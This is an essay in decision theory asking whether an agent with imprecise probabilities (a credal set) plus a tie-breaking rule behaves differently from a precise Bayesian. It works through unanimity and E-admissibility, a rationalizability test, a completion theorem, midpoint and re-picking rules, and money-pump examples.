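# Imprecise probabilities and tie-breaking rules: does the imprecision do any work?

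## The objection, and how to test it

Orthodox Bayesian theory represents an agent's beliefs with one probability function. Imprecise probability models use something looser, most often a set of probability functions. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use these models when the evidence seems too thin or unspecific to support an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of global warming. If 0.75 is a reasonable degree of belief that the mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, it is hard to see why 0.75 would be better than 0.75001.

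The rival model is the precise Bayesian, an agent with one prior (the probability function it starts from) and one utility function. It always maximizes expected utility, and it updates by conditioning, which means that on learning E it changes its probability for X to p(X and E)/p(E). Maximizing expected utility settles almost every choice for such an agent. An agent with a set of probability functions often needs a further rule to choose, because some of its functions favor one option and some another. Critics argue that once this rule is in place, the agent acts just like some precise Bayesian, so anything good about how it acts comes from the rule and the imprecision contributes nothing.

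### One event, one bet, two rules

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and travel-size toothpaste out of a bag, in that order. Elga asks how probable it is that the next object will also be toothpaste (event H). He thinks that rational agents have exact probabilities, but he lets his opponents answer with an interval from 10% to 80%. Their agent then has a *credal set*, the set of probability functions that represents its imprecise beliefs. Here the set contains every function that gives H a probability p between 0.1 and 0.8. A credal set is often pictured as a committee in which each member holds one of these functions as a complete opinion.

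Suppose we now offer the agent, whose utility is linear in dollars, a bet that loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. The expected gain is −10p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 25p, which is $12.50 at p = 0.1, zero at p = 0.6 and −$5 at p = 0.8. The committee members therefore disagree about whether to take the bet.

Two rules for such cases matter most. The *unanimity rule*, called maximality in the technical literature, permits an option unless some other available option has higher expected utility on every member of the credal set. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) names the statistician Peter Walley as its proponent and notes that the idea already appears in a 1962 paper by Robert Aumann. *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it is best in the menu according to at least one member of the set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment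 of choices* (2022) credits this rule to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

With only two options the rules agree, as Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out, and both let the agent take the $15 bet or leave it. On larger menus they can part ways. Troffaes's example uses a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70, and three of his six options are enough to show the gap:

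- 4 units of utility on tails and nothing on heads;
- 3 on heads and 2 on tails;
- a sure 2.35.

The sure 2.35 passes the unanimity rule because neither rival is better on every probability in the set. It beats the tails bet when heads has probability 0.70 (2.35 against 1.2), and it beats the mixed option when heads has probability 0.28 (2.35 against 2.28). But it does at least as well as the tails bet only when the probability of heads is at least 0.4125, and at least as well as the mixed option only when that probability is at most 0.35. No probability meets both conditions, so the sure 2.35 is never the best of the three and E-admissibility excludes it.

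Neither rule tells the agent whether to accept or decline the $15 bet, but the agent must do one or the other. It needs a *tie-breaker*, a rule that selects one option from those the credal set permits. Suppose the tie-breaker is deterministic, meaning it always selects the same act in the same circumstances. Defenders of imprecise beliefs have long attached such rules to their theories. Elga reports that Levi adds to E-admissibility further conditions that depend on the agent's value judgments, and that the recommendations of Teddy Seidenfeld's theory depend on the "security rule" the agent adopts.

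The range of bets that the tie-breaker decides depends on the set of probabilities. If the bet still loses $10 when H is true but wins an amount w when H is false, it breaks even at w = 10p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of H. That is about $1.11 for the lowest probability in the set, 0.1, and $40 for the highest, 0.8. Below $1.11 the bet has a negative expected value for every p in the set, and above $40 it has a positive one. The tie-breaker decides only when w is between these amounts.

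Unanimity also produces *incomplete preferences*, which means it leaves some pairs of options unranked, even after a small improvement to one of them. Suppose the $15 bet pays a dollar more in both states, so that it loses $9 or wins $16. Its expected gain now runs from −$4 to $13.50, and the committee still splits. An agent that was indifferent between the original bet and not betting would take the improved bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this contrast against a standard behaviorist reply, which is that an agent always picks something, so observers may as well treat its pick as its preference. A single pick doesn't distinguish indifference from incomplete preference, but picks before and after a small improvement can.

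### The argument in four steps

Suppose that someone proposes to make an agent safer, in the sense of more cautious, by giving it a credal set in place of a prior. The objection runs:

1. The credal set and the tie-breaker together fix what the agent does in every situation.
2. Whatever an agent with fixed behavior does, some precise Bayesian does too, perhaps one with an unusual prior or utility function.
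3. For safety, only behavior matters.
4. So the credal set is idle. One could put the Bayesian in the agent's place and lose no safety, and any safety the agent had came from the tie-breaker.

Versions of this objection appear in informal discussions. *A note against the maximality rule*, a forum post, argues that in the interesting cases unanimity gives the same result as a precise Bayesian with exactly even odds. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a question that Anthony DiGiovanni posted in July 2024, opened an exchange in which the objection is stated for AI agents. The even-odds version does not hold in general. On a bet that wins or loses $10, the even-odds Bayesian is indifferent and the credal set from 0.1 to 0.8 permits either act, so the two match. If the bet instead wins $11 or loses $9, the Bayesian must accept, while the credal set still permits either act. But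 the objector can use any prior, not just even odds.

The set of probabilities and the tie-breaker jointly fix behavior by construction, provided the tie-breaker is deterministic and covers every case. The claim that only behavior matters is disputed, though mostly on a related question. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that good performance gives very little guidance about which beliefs and decisions are rational, and that we need to appeal to other principles, such as Occam's razor. Their argument concerns why an agent should believe what it does. Someone worried about safety wants to know what the agent will do, and can accept that only behavior matters as long as "behavior" includes what the agent would do in situations that have not yet come up.

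That leaves the premise that every agent with fixed behavior has a Bayesian double, and the inference that the imprecision is therefore idle. The inference fails even if the premise is true. Suppose an agent's tie-breaker is to decline whenever declining is permitted, and the agent is offered bets that lose $10 if H is true and win w otherwise. If the agent's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, it accepts only when w is above $40, exactly like a Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.8. If the tie-breaker stays the same but the set narrows to run from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent accepts whenever w is above $10, like a Bayesian at 0.5. A prior reproduces the behavior both times, but it is a different prior, and only the set changed. So the fact that a prior can reproduce the agent's behavior doesn't show that the tie-breaker alone determined it.

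The objector can still make a weaker claim, that anyone who knew 0.8 was the right number could have used it directly instead of the set. The claim is only that a single prior could replace the set, and whether it could depends on how much behavior that prior has to reproduce.

### Three strengths of "acts just like"

An agent might match a Bayesian in one decision, meaning that its act maximizes expected utility on some prior. A more demanding match covers a plan, which specifies completely and in advance what the agent will do at every point of a decision problem with several steps. One prior must then account for every step, including the steps that depend on what the agent learns on the way. The most demanding match covers all the problems the agent might face, related or not, with the same prior in each.

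Suppose the agent takes the $15 bet but turns down the same bet with a dollar added. Taking the original bet maximizes expected utility if p is at most 0.6, and declining the improved one does so if p is at least 0.64. Both thresholds lie inside the credal set, so each act is E-admissible, but no single p makes both acts optimal. If the two offers are steps in one sequence that the agent knew about in advance, no Bayesian would choose the same plan. If they belong to separate problems, the agent's choices in each problem may match those of some Bayesian, but no one Bayesian would make the same choices in both.

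Defenders of imprecise beliefs have noticed this, and some accept it. In a passage that Elga quotes, Levi denies that a rational agent must optimize "relative to the same probability distribution" in two different hypothetical problems. According to Elga, Levi thinks this is unavoidable once we allow indeterminate probability judgments, and that requiring the same distribution would make an agent's probability judgments too rigid over time. On that view, a failure to match across problems is not a defect. But it is still a difference in behavior, and the objection now concerns only whether there is such a difference.

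A closer match between the agent and a Bayesian is more useful to the objector because it supports more predictions. A designer who knows that an agent always acts like a Bayesian with probability 0.8 for H can predict how it will respond to new bets. If the designer knows only that each act fits some prior, possibly a different one each time, they can predict very little, because some prior supports almost any choice between two options, except choosing one that pays less than the other in every state.

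### The test

Write each choice as a payoff difference: in every state, what the chosen option pays minus what the option passed up pays. A choice from a menu of several options gives one difference for each option passed up. A prior *rationalizes* the choices when each of them maximizes expected utility for that prior, which is to say when every difference has an expected value of zero or more. Then, for finitely many states:

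*One prior rationalizes all the choices exactly when no weighted sum of the differences, with weights of zero or more, is negative in every state.*

One direction has a short proof. Suppose a prior p gives each of the differences d₁, …, dₙ an expected value of zero or more. For any non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, the expected value of λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ is the same weighted sum of the individual expected values, so it is also zero or more. Since an expected value is an average over the states, λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ cannot be negative in every state.

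The other direction follows from a separating-hyperplane argument. Each payoff vector is a point in a space with one axis per state. The weighted sums form a cone with its tip at the origin, and the points that are negative on every axis form a region. If the cone and the region never meet, a flat surface through the origin separates them. A vector at right angles to that surface can be chosen with no negative components, and rescaling those components to add up to 1 gives the prior. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) states the same equivalence as a pair of linear programs, one that searches for the damaging weights and one that searches for the prior.

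The agent that takes the $15 bet and refuses the improved one gives the simplest illustration:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet (−$10 / +$15) | −10 | +15 |
| Declines the improved bet (−$9 / +$16) | +9 | −16 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 |

With both weights equal to 1, the sum is negative in both states, so no prior rationalizes the pair. The agent has also suffered a *sure loss*, meaning that another combination of choices available to it would have left it better off in every state. If it had swapped the two answers, it would have been a dollar richer whatever came out of the bag.

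An agent's choices can fit no prior without producing a sure loss. Suppose we halve the stakes of the improved bet, so that it loses $4.50 or wins $8, and the agent declines it while taking the original. The payoff differences between what the agent chose and what it rejected are now (−10, +15) and (+4.50, −8), where the first number in each pair is the difference if H is true. Their unweighted sum is (−5.50, +7), and none of the other three combinations of answers would have paid more in both states. But giving the second difference a weight of 2 makes the sum (−1, −1), so no prior fits the choices. The weights correspond to repeating a bet or raising its stakes. If the agent were offered the half-size bet twice and declined it both times, while still taking the original, it would end up $1 worse off in either state than if it had given the opposite answers.

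The test covers all three strengths. For one decision, the list holds the differences from that menu. For a plan, each entry is the chosen plan's total payoff minus another plan's, state by state, and the states must be fine enough to record what the agent might learn. For behavior across problems, one list holds the differences from all of them. That list may be infinite, but with finitely many states, if every finite part of it has a prior that fits, then a single prior fits the whole list.

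Even in a single decision, the unanimity rule can permit an act that no prior rationalizes, inside the credal set or outside it. In Troffaes's coin example, the options include a sure 2.35, a tails bet that pays 4 on tails and 0 on heads, and a mixed option that pays 2 on tails and 3 on heads. The unanimity rule permits the sure 2.35. But Troffaes notes that taking the tails bet with probability 20% and the mixed option with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, so under any prior at least one of those two options has a higher expected payoff than 2.35. An agent who follows the unanimity rule and breaks ties in favor of sure things would therefore make a choice that no Bayesian would make.

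The test allows ties. An agent that takes the $15 bet in the morning and declines the identical bet in the afternoon has differences that cancel to (0, 0). It passes, because a Bayesian with p at exactly 0.6 is indifferent and may answer either way. If the choices express strict preferences, a stricter test applies, and the agent fails it. *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014) proves the result behind this test: some prior that gives every state positive probability makes every difference strictly positive in expectation exactly when no weighted sum of the differences, except the one with all weights zero, is zero or less in every state.

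### Why utility has to stay put

The objection allows the Bayesian double an unusual utility function as well as an unusual prior. Without some limit, this makes the premise about doubles trivially true. For any behavior, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the act the agent performs in each situation and 0 to every alternative. Every prior then rationalizes everything the agent does. The agent that refused the extra dollar, for example, counts as liking to refuse it. The same construction works for a reckless agent, a cautious one and one that acts at random, so saying that an agent acts like some Bayesian no longer rules out any behavior.

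A less blatant version lets the value of money vary with the state. A Bayesian who gives H a probability of 0.6 and values every dollar equally makes the same bets as one who gives H a probability of 0.5 and counts a dollar as worth 1.2 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a credal set were idle because something else could replace it without changing behavior, the precise Bayesian's prior would be idle too, which is more than the objector wants to show.

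So the payoffs in the test must be measured on a scale that does not depend on the state or the act. Troffaes assumes this by measuring gains on "a fixed state-independent utility scale". Elga stipulates an agent that cares only about money. When someone suggests that his agent might dislike breaking its own plans, he answers that this changes the case.

The test also simplifies by assuming that utility is linear in dollars, which Elga calls a mere convenience in his own examples. This assumption can affect the test's result. Consider again the agent that takes the $15 bet and declines the half-size improved one. Suppose its utility function counts losses, and gains up to $8, at face value but treats a $15 win as worth 20. With p = 0.65, the first bet has an expected utility of +0.5 and the second −0.125, so a Bayesian with this utility function would make both choices. No utility function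 that rises with money can explain the choices of the agent that declined the full-size improved bet, because that bet pays a dollar more in each state than the one the agent took.

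## An agent that acts on one probability picked from its set

The simplest way to break ties is to pick one probability function from the credal set and maximize expected utility with it. The agent may pick by taste or by a formula. How closely it resembles a Bayesian depends on whether it keeps that function or picks again when evidence arrives.

### Picking once

Take a coin that is either heads-heavy (it lands heads 90% of the time) or tails-heavy (10%). Let q be the probability that it is heads-heavy, and suppose the agent's credal set contains every q from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent picks q = 0.45 and keeps it. A ticket that pays $100 if the coin is heads-heavy, and nothing otherwise, is then worth $45 to the agent. It buys the ticket below that price and refuses it above, so in a single decision it acts as a Bayesian with q = 0.45 would.

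They also match over a plan. Suppose the agent sees one toss before it decides about the ticket. The usual way to update a credal set, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to condition each member separately and drop any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. The picked function is a member, so the agent conditions it with the rest. After heads, q rises from 0.45 to

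0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.880,

and after tails it falls to 0.083. The expected payoff of a plan is the probability of heads times the expected payoff of what the agent would do after heads, plus the corresponding product for tails. An agent that takes the best act after each outcome makes both terms as large as they can be, and therefore the sum. No other plan does better at q = 0.45, and the same reasoning covers plans with more steps.

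For the match to hold across separate problems, the agent must also have picked a whole probability function, not just a number for one event. That function covers coins, rainfall and copper prices, so the same prior accounts for every choice the agent makes.

No observer could distinguish this agent from one that had believed 0.45 all along and couldn't report the number exactly. The encyclopedia credits Levi with distinguishing beliefs that the agent or an observer has measured badly from beliefs that are themselves indeterminate. It also cites Steele's (2007) point that if the imprecision is only bad measurement, the agent's rational choices maximize expected utility relative to one member of the set. An agent that picks once and keeps its pick fits that description. Once it has picked, deleting every other member of its credal set would not change its later choices.

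### Elga's argument against strict rules

Elga considers the *midpoint rule*, under which an agent evaluates bets using the probability at the center of its interval. If its probability for H runs from 10% to 80%, it bets as though the probability were 45%, so it values a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45.

Elga objects that the rule undercuts the reason for having an interval, which was that the evidence cannot fix an exact number. If the evidence fixes the interval, and the rule turns the interval into a price of $45.000..., then the evidence has fixed an exact price. Elga finds an exact price as suspicious as an exact probability. He concludes that the midpoint rule, and strict rules like it, defeat the purpose of unsharp probabilities.

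The argument works only if the evidence determines both the interval and the probability the agent picks from it. It doesn't apply to an agent that picks arbitrarily, because another agent with the same evidence and set might pick 0.3 and pay at most $30. But this does little to help defenders of imprecision. Elga notes that requiring exact probabilities is compatible with the same evidence permitting more than one of them, though he does not claim that this ever happens. Someone who thinks the evidence allows any q between 0.1 and 0.8, and that each agent must settle on one, predicts the same behavior without credal sets.

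The midpoint rule also has a defect that picking a function from the set avoids. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, notes that the philosophers James Joyce and Sarah Moss consider it incoherent as a general rule. For example, if the credal set for a three-horse race consists of the probability assignments (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and all their weighted averages, each horse's chance of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Each midpoint is then 0.4, and the three add up to 1.2. An agent that applies the rule to each horse separately will pay up to $40 for a ticket that returns $100 if that horse wins, so it can spend $120 on all three tickets and collect only $100 whichever horse wins. Lennertz therefore restates the rule so that the agent always acts on one function from its set, and then asks in what sense that function is not simply the agent's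 precise credence.

### Any orderly tie-breaker amounts to a pick

A tie-breaker need not mention picking at all. It could be a list of principles, or a habit. Under a few conditions the agent still ends up acting on one member of its set. Describe each option by its utility in each of finitely many states, and write f ≽ g if the agent, with its tie-breaker in place, prefers f to g or is indifferent. The conditions are:

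- *Completeness*: for any f and g, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f.
- *Transitivity*: if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
- *Continuity*: if the agent strictly prefers f to g and g to h, then it prefers some mixture of f and h to g, and prefers g to some other mixture of f and h.
- *Independence*: f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h, for any option h and any α between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides never changes the ranking.
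- *Respect for unanimity*: if f has higher expected utility than g on every member of the credal set, the agent strictly prefers f.

An agent that meets all five conditions maximizes expected utility under a single prior. That prior lies in the closed convex hull of the agent's credal set, which consists of the set's members, their weighted averages, and the limits of these.

The proof begins with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, some function V ranks the options as the agent does and respects mixtures, so that V(αf + (1 − α)g) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g). When options are described by their payoffs, V is a weighted sum of the payoffs plus a constant: V(f) = w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ + c.

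We can divide these weights by their sum to get a prior, π, because none of them is negative and at least one is positive. If f has a higher payoff than g in every state, every member of the set favors f, so V(f) must exceed V(g). A negative weight would violate this requirement, because raising the payoff in that state by a large amount and in the others by a tiny amount would lower V. If all the weights were zero, V would never change, which would also violate it.

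Finally, suppose π lies outside the closed convex hull. Then a hyperplane separates π from the hull, so there is a payoff vector d and a number k such that the expected value of d is below k under π and above k under every member of the set. Take the option that pays d − k in each state. Every member gives it a positive expected value, so respect for unanimity requires the agent to prefer it to a payoff of zero. But its expected value under π is negative, so the agent prefers zero. This is a contradiction, so π lies in the hull.

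An agent that acts on a probability outside its credal set can turn down a bet that every probability in the set favors. Suppose the set gives H probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, but the agent bets as though the probability were 0.9. A bet that loses $15 if H is true and wins $85 if H is false has an expected value of 85 − 100p dollars, where p is the probability of H. This is at least $5 for every probability in the set but −$5 at 0.9, so the agent turns the bet down.

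Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting. They give the agent an incomplete ranking, which holds only the preferences the agent can justify and follows unanimity over a set of priors. They also give it a complete ranking, which describes what it eventually chooses. If every justified preference carries over into eventual choice, the priors behind the eventual choices form a subset of the priors behind the justified preferences. If the eventual choices also obey independence, that subset contains only one prior.

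The convex hull matters when the credal set has gaps. Lennertz describes a case, which he credits to Moss, in which your evidence makes it either 1% or 99% likely that your team won last night, and you can't work out which. A correct guess pays $100, and for $20 you can phone a friend who knows the answer. Phoning is worth $80, but the better guess is worth $99 at either probability, so E-admissibility excludes phoning. Unanimity permits it, because neither guess is worth more than $80 at both probabilities. An agent that phones acts like a Bayesian with a prior between 0.2 and 0.8, which is in the hull but not in the set. Lennertz thinks it natural to act here as though the probability were about 50%.

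The objection is strongest when the tie-breaker meets the five conditions, because it is then a theorem that some Bayesian with a single prior behaves as the agent does. That prior need not be unusual, since it is a weighted average of ones the agent already entertains. Anyone who wants the credal set to make a difference to behavior has to give up at least one condition.

Gilboa and colleagues give up independence for eventual choices. Suppose one option pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B, and another pays 1 in state B and nothing in state A. An agent with no information about the states may treat the two as equal. Mixing each of them half and half with the first option leaves the first a gamble but turns the second into a sure 0.5. Gilboa and colleagues think the agent can plausibly prefer the sure payoff.

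The theorem also applies only to preferences at one moment, so an agent can meet all five conditions before seeing some evidence and again afterwards with an unrelated prior.

### Picking again after the evidence

Suppose the agent with the coin reapplies the midpoint rule whenever its set changes. Before the toss it acts on 0.45. After the toss it conditions every member of the set and acts on the new midpoint.

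| | Lowest q | Highest q | Midpoint | 0.45 after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| After heads | 0.500 | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.880 |
| After tails | 0.012 | 0.308 | 0.160 | 0.083 |

The last two columns differ because conditioning does not move all the probabilities by the same amount. After heads, q becomes 0.9q/(0.1 + 0.8q), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising the starting q from 0.1 to 0.45 raises the result from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.8 adds only 0.09. The midpoint of the new range is therefore well below 0.88, the updated value of the old midpoint. After tails the curve bends the other way, so the new midpoint is above the updated value of the old one. In both cases the agent reacts less to the toss than a Bayesian would.

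Each choice still fits some probability in the set. Before the toss, the agent bets like a Bayesian with a prior of 0.45, after heads like one with a prior of 0.237, and after tails like one with a prior of 0.631. No single prior produces all three bets, so the agent matches a Bayesian in each decision but not over the whole plan.

The mismatch costs money. At q = 0.45 the probability of heads is 0.46, so the expected midpoint after the toss is 0.46 × 0.736 + 0.54 × 0.160, or 0.425. For a Bayesian it would be 0.45, because a Bayesian's expected probability after conditioning equals its current probability. The re-picking agent pays $45 for a ticket that it expects to value at $42.52 after the toss.

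Someone who knows the agent's rule can turn this into a *sure loss* with three trades, each at a price the agent considers fair:

| Trade | If the toss is heads | If the toss is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the $100 ticket for $45 | −45.00 | −45.00 |
| Sells, for $26.52, a bet that pays $57.65 on heads | −31.13 | +26.52 |
| Sells the ticket after the toss at its new price | +73.65 | +15.99 |
| Total | −2.48 | −2.49 |

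The bet on heads is fair because 0.46 × 57.65 is 26.52, and the one-cent difference is due to rounding. Since the agent has sold the ticket, the kind of coin makes no difference. If each trade paid the agent a few cents more, it would prefer to make the trades rather than be indifferent, and it would still end up about $2.40 poorer.

An agent that foresees its own later prices would refuse the opening trade, because it knows that it will sell the ticket for $42.52 on average. But foresight can cause a different loss. Suppose the agent already owns the ticket and learns that, after the toss, a buyer will offer a cent more than its new price. It knows it will sell, so it values the ticket at about $42.53 if the buyer comes and $45 if not. It will therefore pay $2 now to keep the buyer away, which leaves it $2 worse off than if it had let the buyer come and declined the offer. A Bayesian who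 conditions never pays to avoid an offer it is free to decline.

Getting the average right would not protect the agent. Before the toss, it would pay $88.04 for a ticket that is fully refunded if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it resells the ticket for $73.65 and loses $14.39. If it also buys a side bet that costs $6.62 and pays $14.39 on heads, it ends up $6.62 poorer however the coin lands. The same method applied to tails, where the agent's price is too high, takes $4.14. In the three-trade version these two errors partly cancel, which leaves a loss of $2.48. Trades of this kind extract a sure profit whenever the agent's price after some outcome differs from the price it would have agreed to in advance, conditional on that outcome.

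The loss comes from this particular formula, not from re-picking itself. Conditioning multiplies the odds on a heads-heavy coin by 9 after heads and divides them by 9 after tails. Suppose the agent instead picks the geometric mean of the lowest and highest odds, which is the square root of their product. The lowest and highest odds are 1/9 and 4, so it picks odds of 2/3, or q = 0.4. After heads they are 1 and 36, so it picks odds of 6, exactly what a Bayesian who started at 0.4 would have. This agent can re-pick after every toss and never lose money to the trades above, but only because it always picks the function it would have reached by conditioning its first pick.

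### Changing one's mind

Moss denies that a sure loss always shows irrationality. On her account, which Lennertz sets out and extends, an agent with a credal set *identifies* with one member when it has to act and maximizes expected utility using that member. The whole set remains its state of belief, and it may identify with a different member later, even without new evidence.

In Moss's example, your elderly mother must move in either with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. You conclude that it will probably be with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother will use the tickets. The next morning you have second thoughts, and when another friend offers six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, you refuse because you will need the miles to visit her. If you had accepted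 both offers, you would have one more bus ticket. Moss thinks people can rationally change their minds in this way about questions they cannot settle, and she compares the case to a moral dilemma.

She adds that people are seldom psychologically able to switch quickly or effortlessly from identifying with one probability to identifying with another. This is her answer to Elga's own pair of bets, which are offered one right after the other.

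Someone might object that this is just an agent with exact probabilities that change from time to time. Moss replies that there is no real difference between the two descriptions. Lennertz thinks there is, because in one of them the imprecise belief stays in place throughout. He identifies the attitude Moss describes with acceptance, which means taking something for granted in one context in order to reason or act. A builder may plan on the assumption that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range without believing that they will.

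The distinction helps with Elga's objection to any view on which acting narrows an agent's beliefs. If choosing a rain poncho over a suede jacket made the agent more confident of rain, its opinion would have changed without any evidence about the weather. If the agent has only accepted a probability, its opinion about rain has not changed. *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) similarly distinguishes agents that make a genuine but arbitrary judgment when they have to act from agents that stay uncertain and keep track of their actions to avoid conflicts among them.

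Moss's agent is not equivalent to any one Bayesian, and its credal set affects what it does. Whichever member it identifies with, it will pay at least $50 for the ticket after heads and at most about $30.77 after tails. To predict this for an agent whose exact probability shifts, we would have to limit where it can shift, and those limits would amount to a credal set. Lennertz allows exceptions in which you act on a probability outside your set. For example, you might accept a 25% chance that your keys are in the office, though you believe it is 1–5%, because your partner won't help you search otherwise.

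This difference does not make the agent safer. An agent that identifies with 0.8 in the morning and 0.1 in the afternoon can buy the ticket for $80 and sell it for $10. The wider its set, the more it can lose this way.

Seamus Bradley's objection to Moss concerns people whose choices are steady. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires the probability of blue to be below 1/3, and the second requires it to be above 1/3. If someone repeatedly offers the two choices back to back, Moss's agent would have to switch to a different probability in her set every time to keep both preferences, which her psychological limit is supposed to prevent.

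Lennertz replies that the limit depends on context, not time. A student can accept Newton's laws in a mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in a cosmology class at one, every day. Similarly, a cautious person can accept a low probability of blue in one choice and a high one in the other. But then their caution determines which probability they accept, and the accepted probability adds nothing to the explanation of the choice. An agent that always accepts whichever probability counts against the less certain bet comes close to following the worst-case rule.

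### Justifying a choice

None of this helps defend an agent that picks once and keeps its pick, since that agent never changes its mind. DiGiovanni replies that the set is there to explain or justify what an agent does and need not help predict it, which would also cover this agent.

The ticket on the coin shows what this could mean. Gilboa and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. An agent with the set from 0.1 to 0.8 can convince others that buying the ticket for $5 is right, because its expected value is at least $10 under every probability in the set. If the agent has picked 0.45, it will also pay $44, but it can claim only that others cannot convince it that this is wrong. A Bayesian at 0.45 also buys at both prices, but for the Bayesian the two purchases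 differ only in expected profit.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce thinks a theory limited to choice behavior cannot make sense of explanations that show why a choice was reasonable. The encyclopedia also quotes Mark Kaplan's objection that an agent that met the orthodox demand for exact probabilities would not be "giving evidence its due".

The reply is reasonable about what makes choices rational, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety, which concerns what the agent will do. The agent that picked 0.45 and the Bayesian whose probability is 0.45 make the same purchases. Their behavior would differ only if someone asked which purchases all of the agent's probabilities support and then used the answer, which the Bayesian could not give without a set of its own.

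Jennifer Rose Carr disputes the reply while granting that evidence can be indeterminate. She argues that indeterminate evidence places indeterminate requirements on credences, and that the credences themselves may always be precise. On her view, an agent with a credence of 0.45 could defend its $44 purchase on the grounds that the evidence doesn't determinately rule out 0.45. The range from 0.1 to 0.8 would then describe what the evidence allows, and the agent's own belief would be a single number.

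## An agent that uses a fixed ranking, or a probability from outside the set

If a tie-breaker keeps the agent's preferences transitive and meets the other four conditions of the theorem on completions, the agent becomes a Bayesian with one prior. The easiest way to lose transitivity is to break ties with a fixed list. Suppose the agent eliminates options with the unanimity rule, then picks the remaining option that ranks highest on the list, which can be as arbitrary as alphabetical order.

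### Three options and a list

Let the agent's probability for H again run from 0.1 to 0.8, and give it three options:

- x pays $100 if H is true and nothing otherwise;
- x+ pays a dollar more than x in both states, so $101 or $1;
- y pays $45 in both states.

The list puts x first, y second and x+ last. When the agent chooses between two options at a time, it chooses as follows:

| Menu | Expected values over the set | Choice | What a single prior would need |
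|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x: $10 to $80; y: $45 | x, by the list | 100p at least 45 |
| y or x+ | y: $45; x+: $11 to $81 | y, by the list | 100p at most 44 |
| x+ or x | x+ is worth $1 more at every p | x+, by unanimity | any p |

No p meets the first two requirements, so no prior rationalizes the choices. In the test's terms, the payoff differences are (55, −45) for taking x over y and (−56, 44) for taking y over x+, and they add up to (−1, −1). An unusual utility function doesn't help either, because if utility rises with money, anyone who likes x at least as much as y must like x+ better than y. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) applies the general point that cyclic choices between pairs are incompatible with maximizing any one strict ranking.

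Each of the three choices looks Bayesian on its own. A probability of 0.5 supports x over y, and 0.3 supports y over x+. On larger menus, even a single choice can fail to match any Bayesian's, because the fixed ranking may favor an option that unanimity permits but no prior supports, such as the sure 2.35 in Troffaes's coin example.

A trader can exploit the cycle. Suppose the agent holds x+.

1. The trader offers y in exchange, and the agent accepts because y is higher on its list.
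2. The trader offers x for y, and the agent accepts for the same reason. It now holds x, which pays a dollar less than what it started with in either state.
3. The trader offers x+ for x and 90 cents. Every member of the credal set values this exchange at 10 cents, so the agent accepts.

The agent holds x+ again and is 90 cents poorer. The trader can repeat the round as long as the agent's earlier payments don't change the order in which the list ranks the three contracts.

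According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, an argument of this kind should show that an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the situation in advance. This agent can avoid the loss by looking ahead. If the trader announces the first two offers together, the agent can foresee that it will later swap y for x, so accepting y now means giving up x+ for x. Unanimity rules that out, and the agent keeps x+. But looking ahead only helps with offers it can foresee. If it chooses x over y on one day and y over x+ on another, it ends up with x and y. The opposite choices would have given it y and x+, a dollar more in both states.

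The cycle requires both the list and the credal set. An agent that followed only the list would never cycle, though it would turn down a free dollar by taking x over x+. The set alone would not settle the choice between x and y. Together they produce a cycle whenever the lowest probability for H is 0.44 or less and the highest is 0.45 or more, so the interval from 0.44 to 0.45 is enough. If x+ pays only a cent more than x, an interval a hundred times narrower is enough, given a suitable price for y. Here the imprecision does affect behavior in a way that no prior can copy, but the cycle it helps produce is a defect.

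### Shortlists in economics

Economists study the same procedure as a model of how people choose. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice*, define a *rational shortlist method* as a rule that applies two fixed relations in a fixed order. The first eliminates options, and the second selects one from the shortlist that remains. They want to explain why people's choices often run in cycles. In one experiment they cite, 64% of subjects had at least one cycle among only three options.

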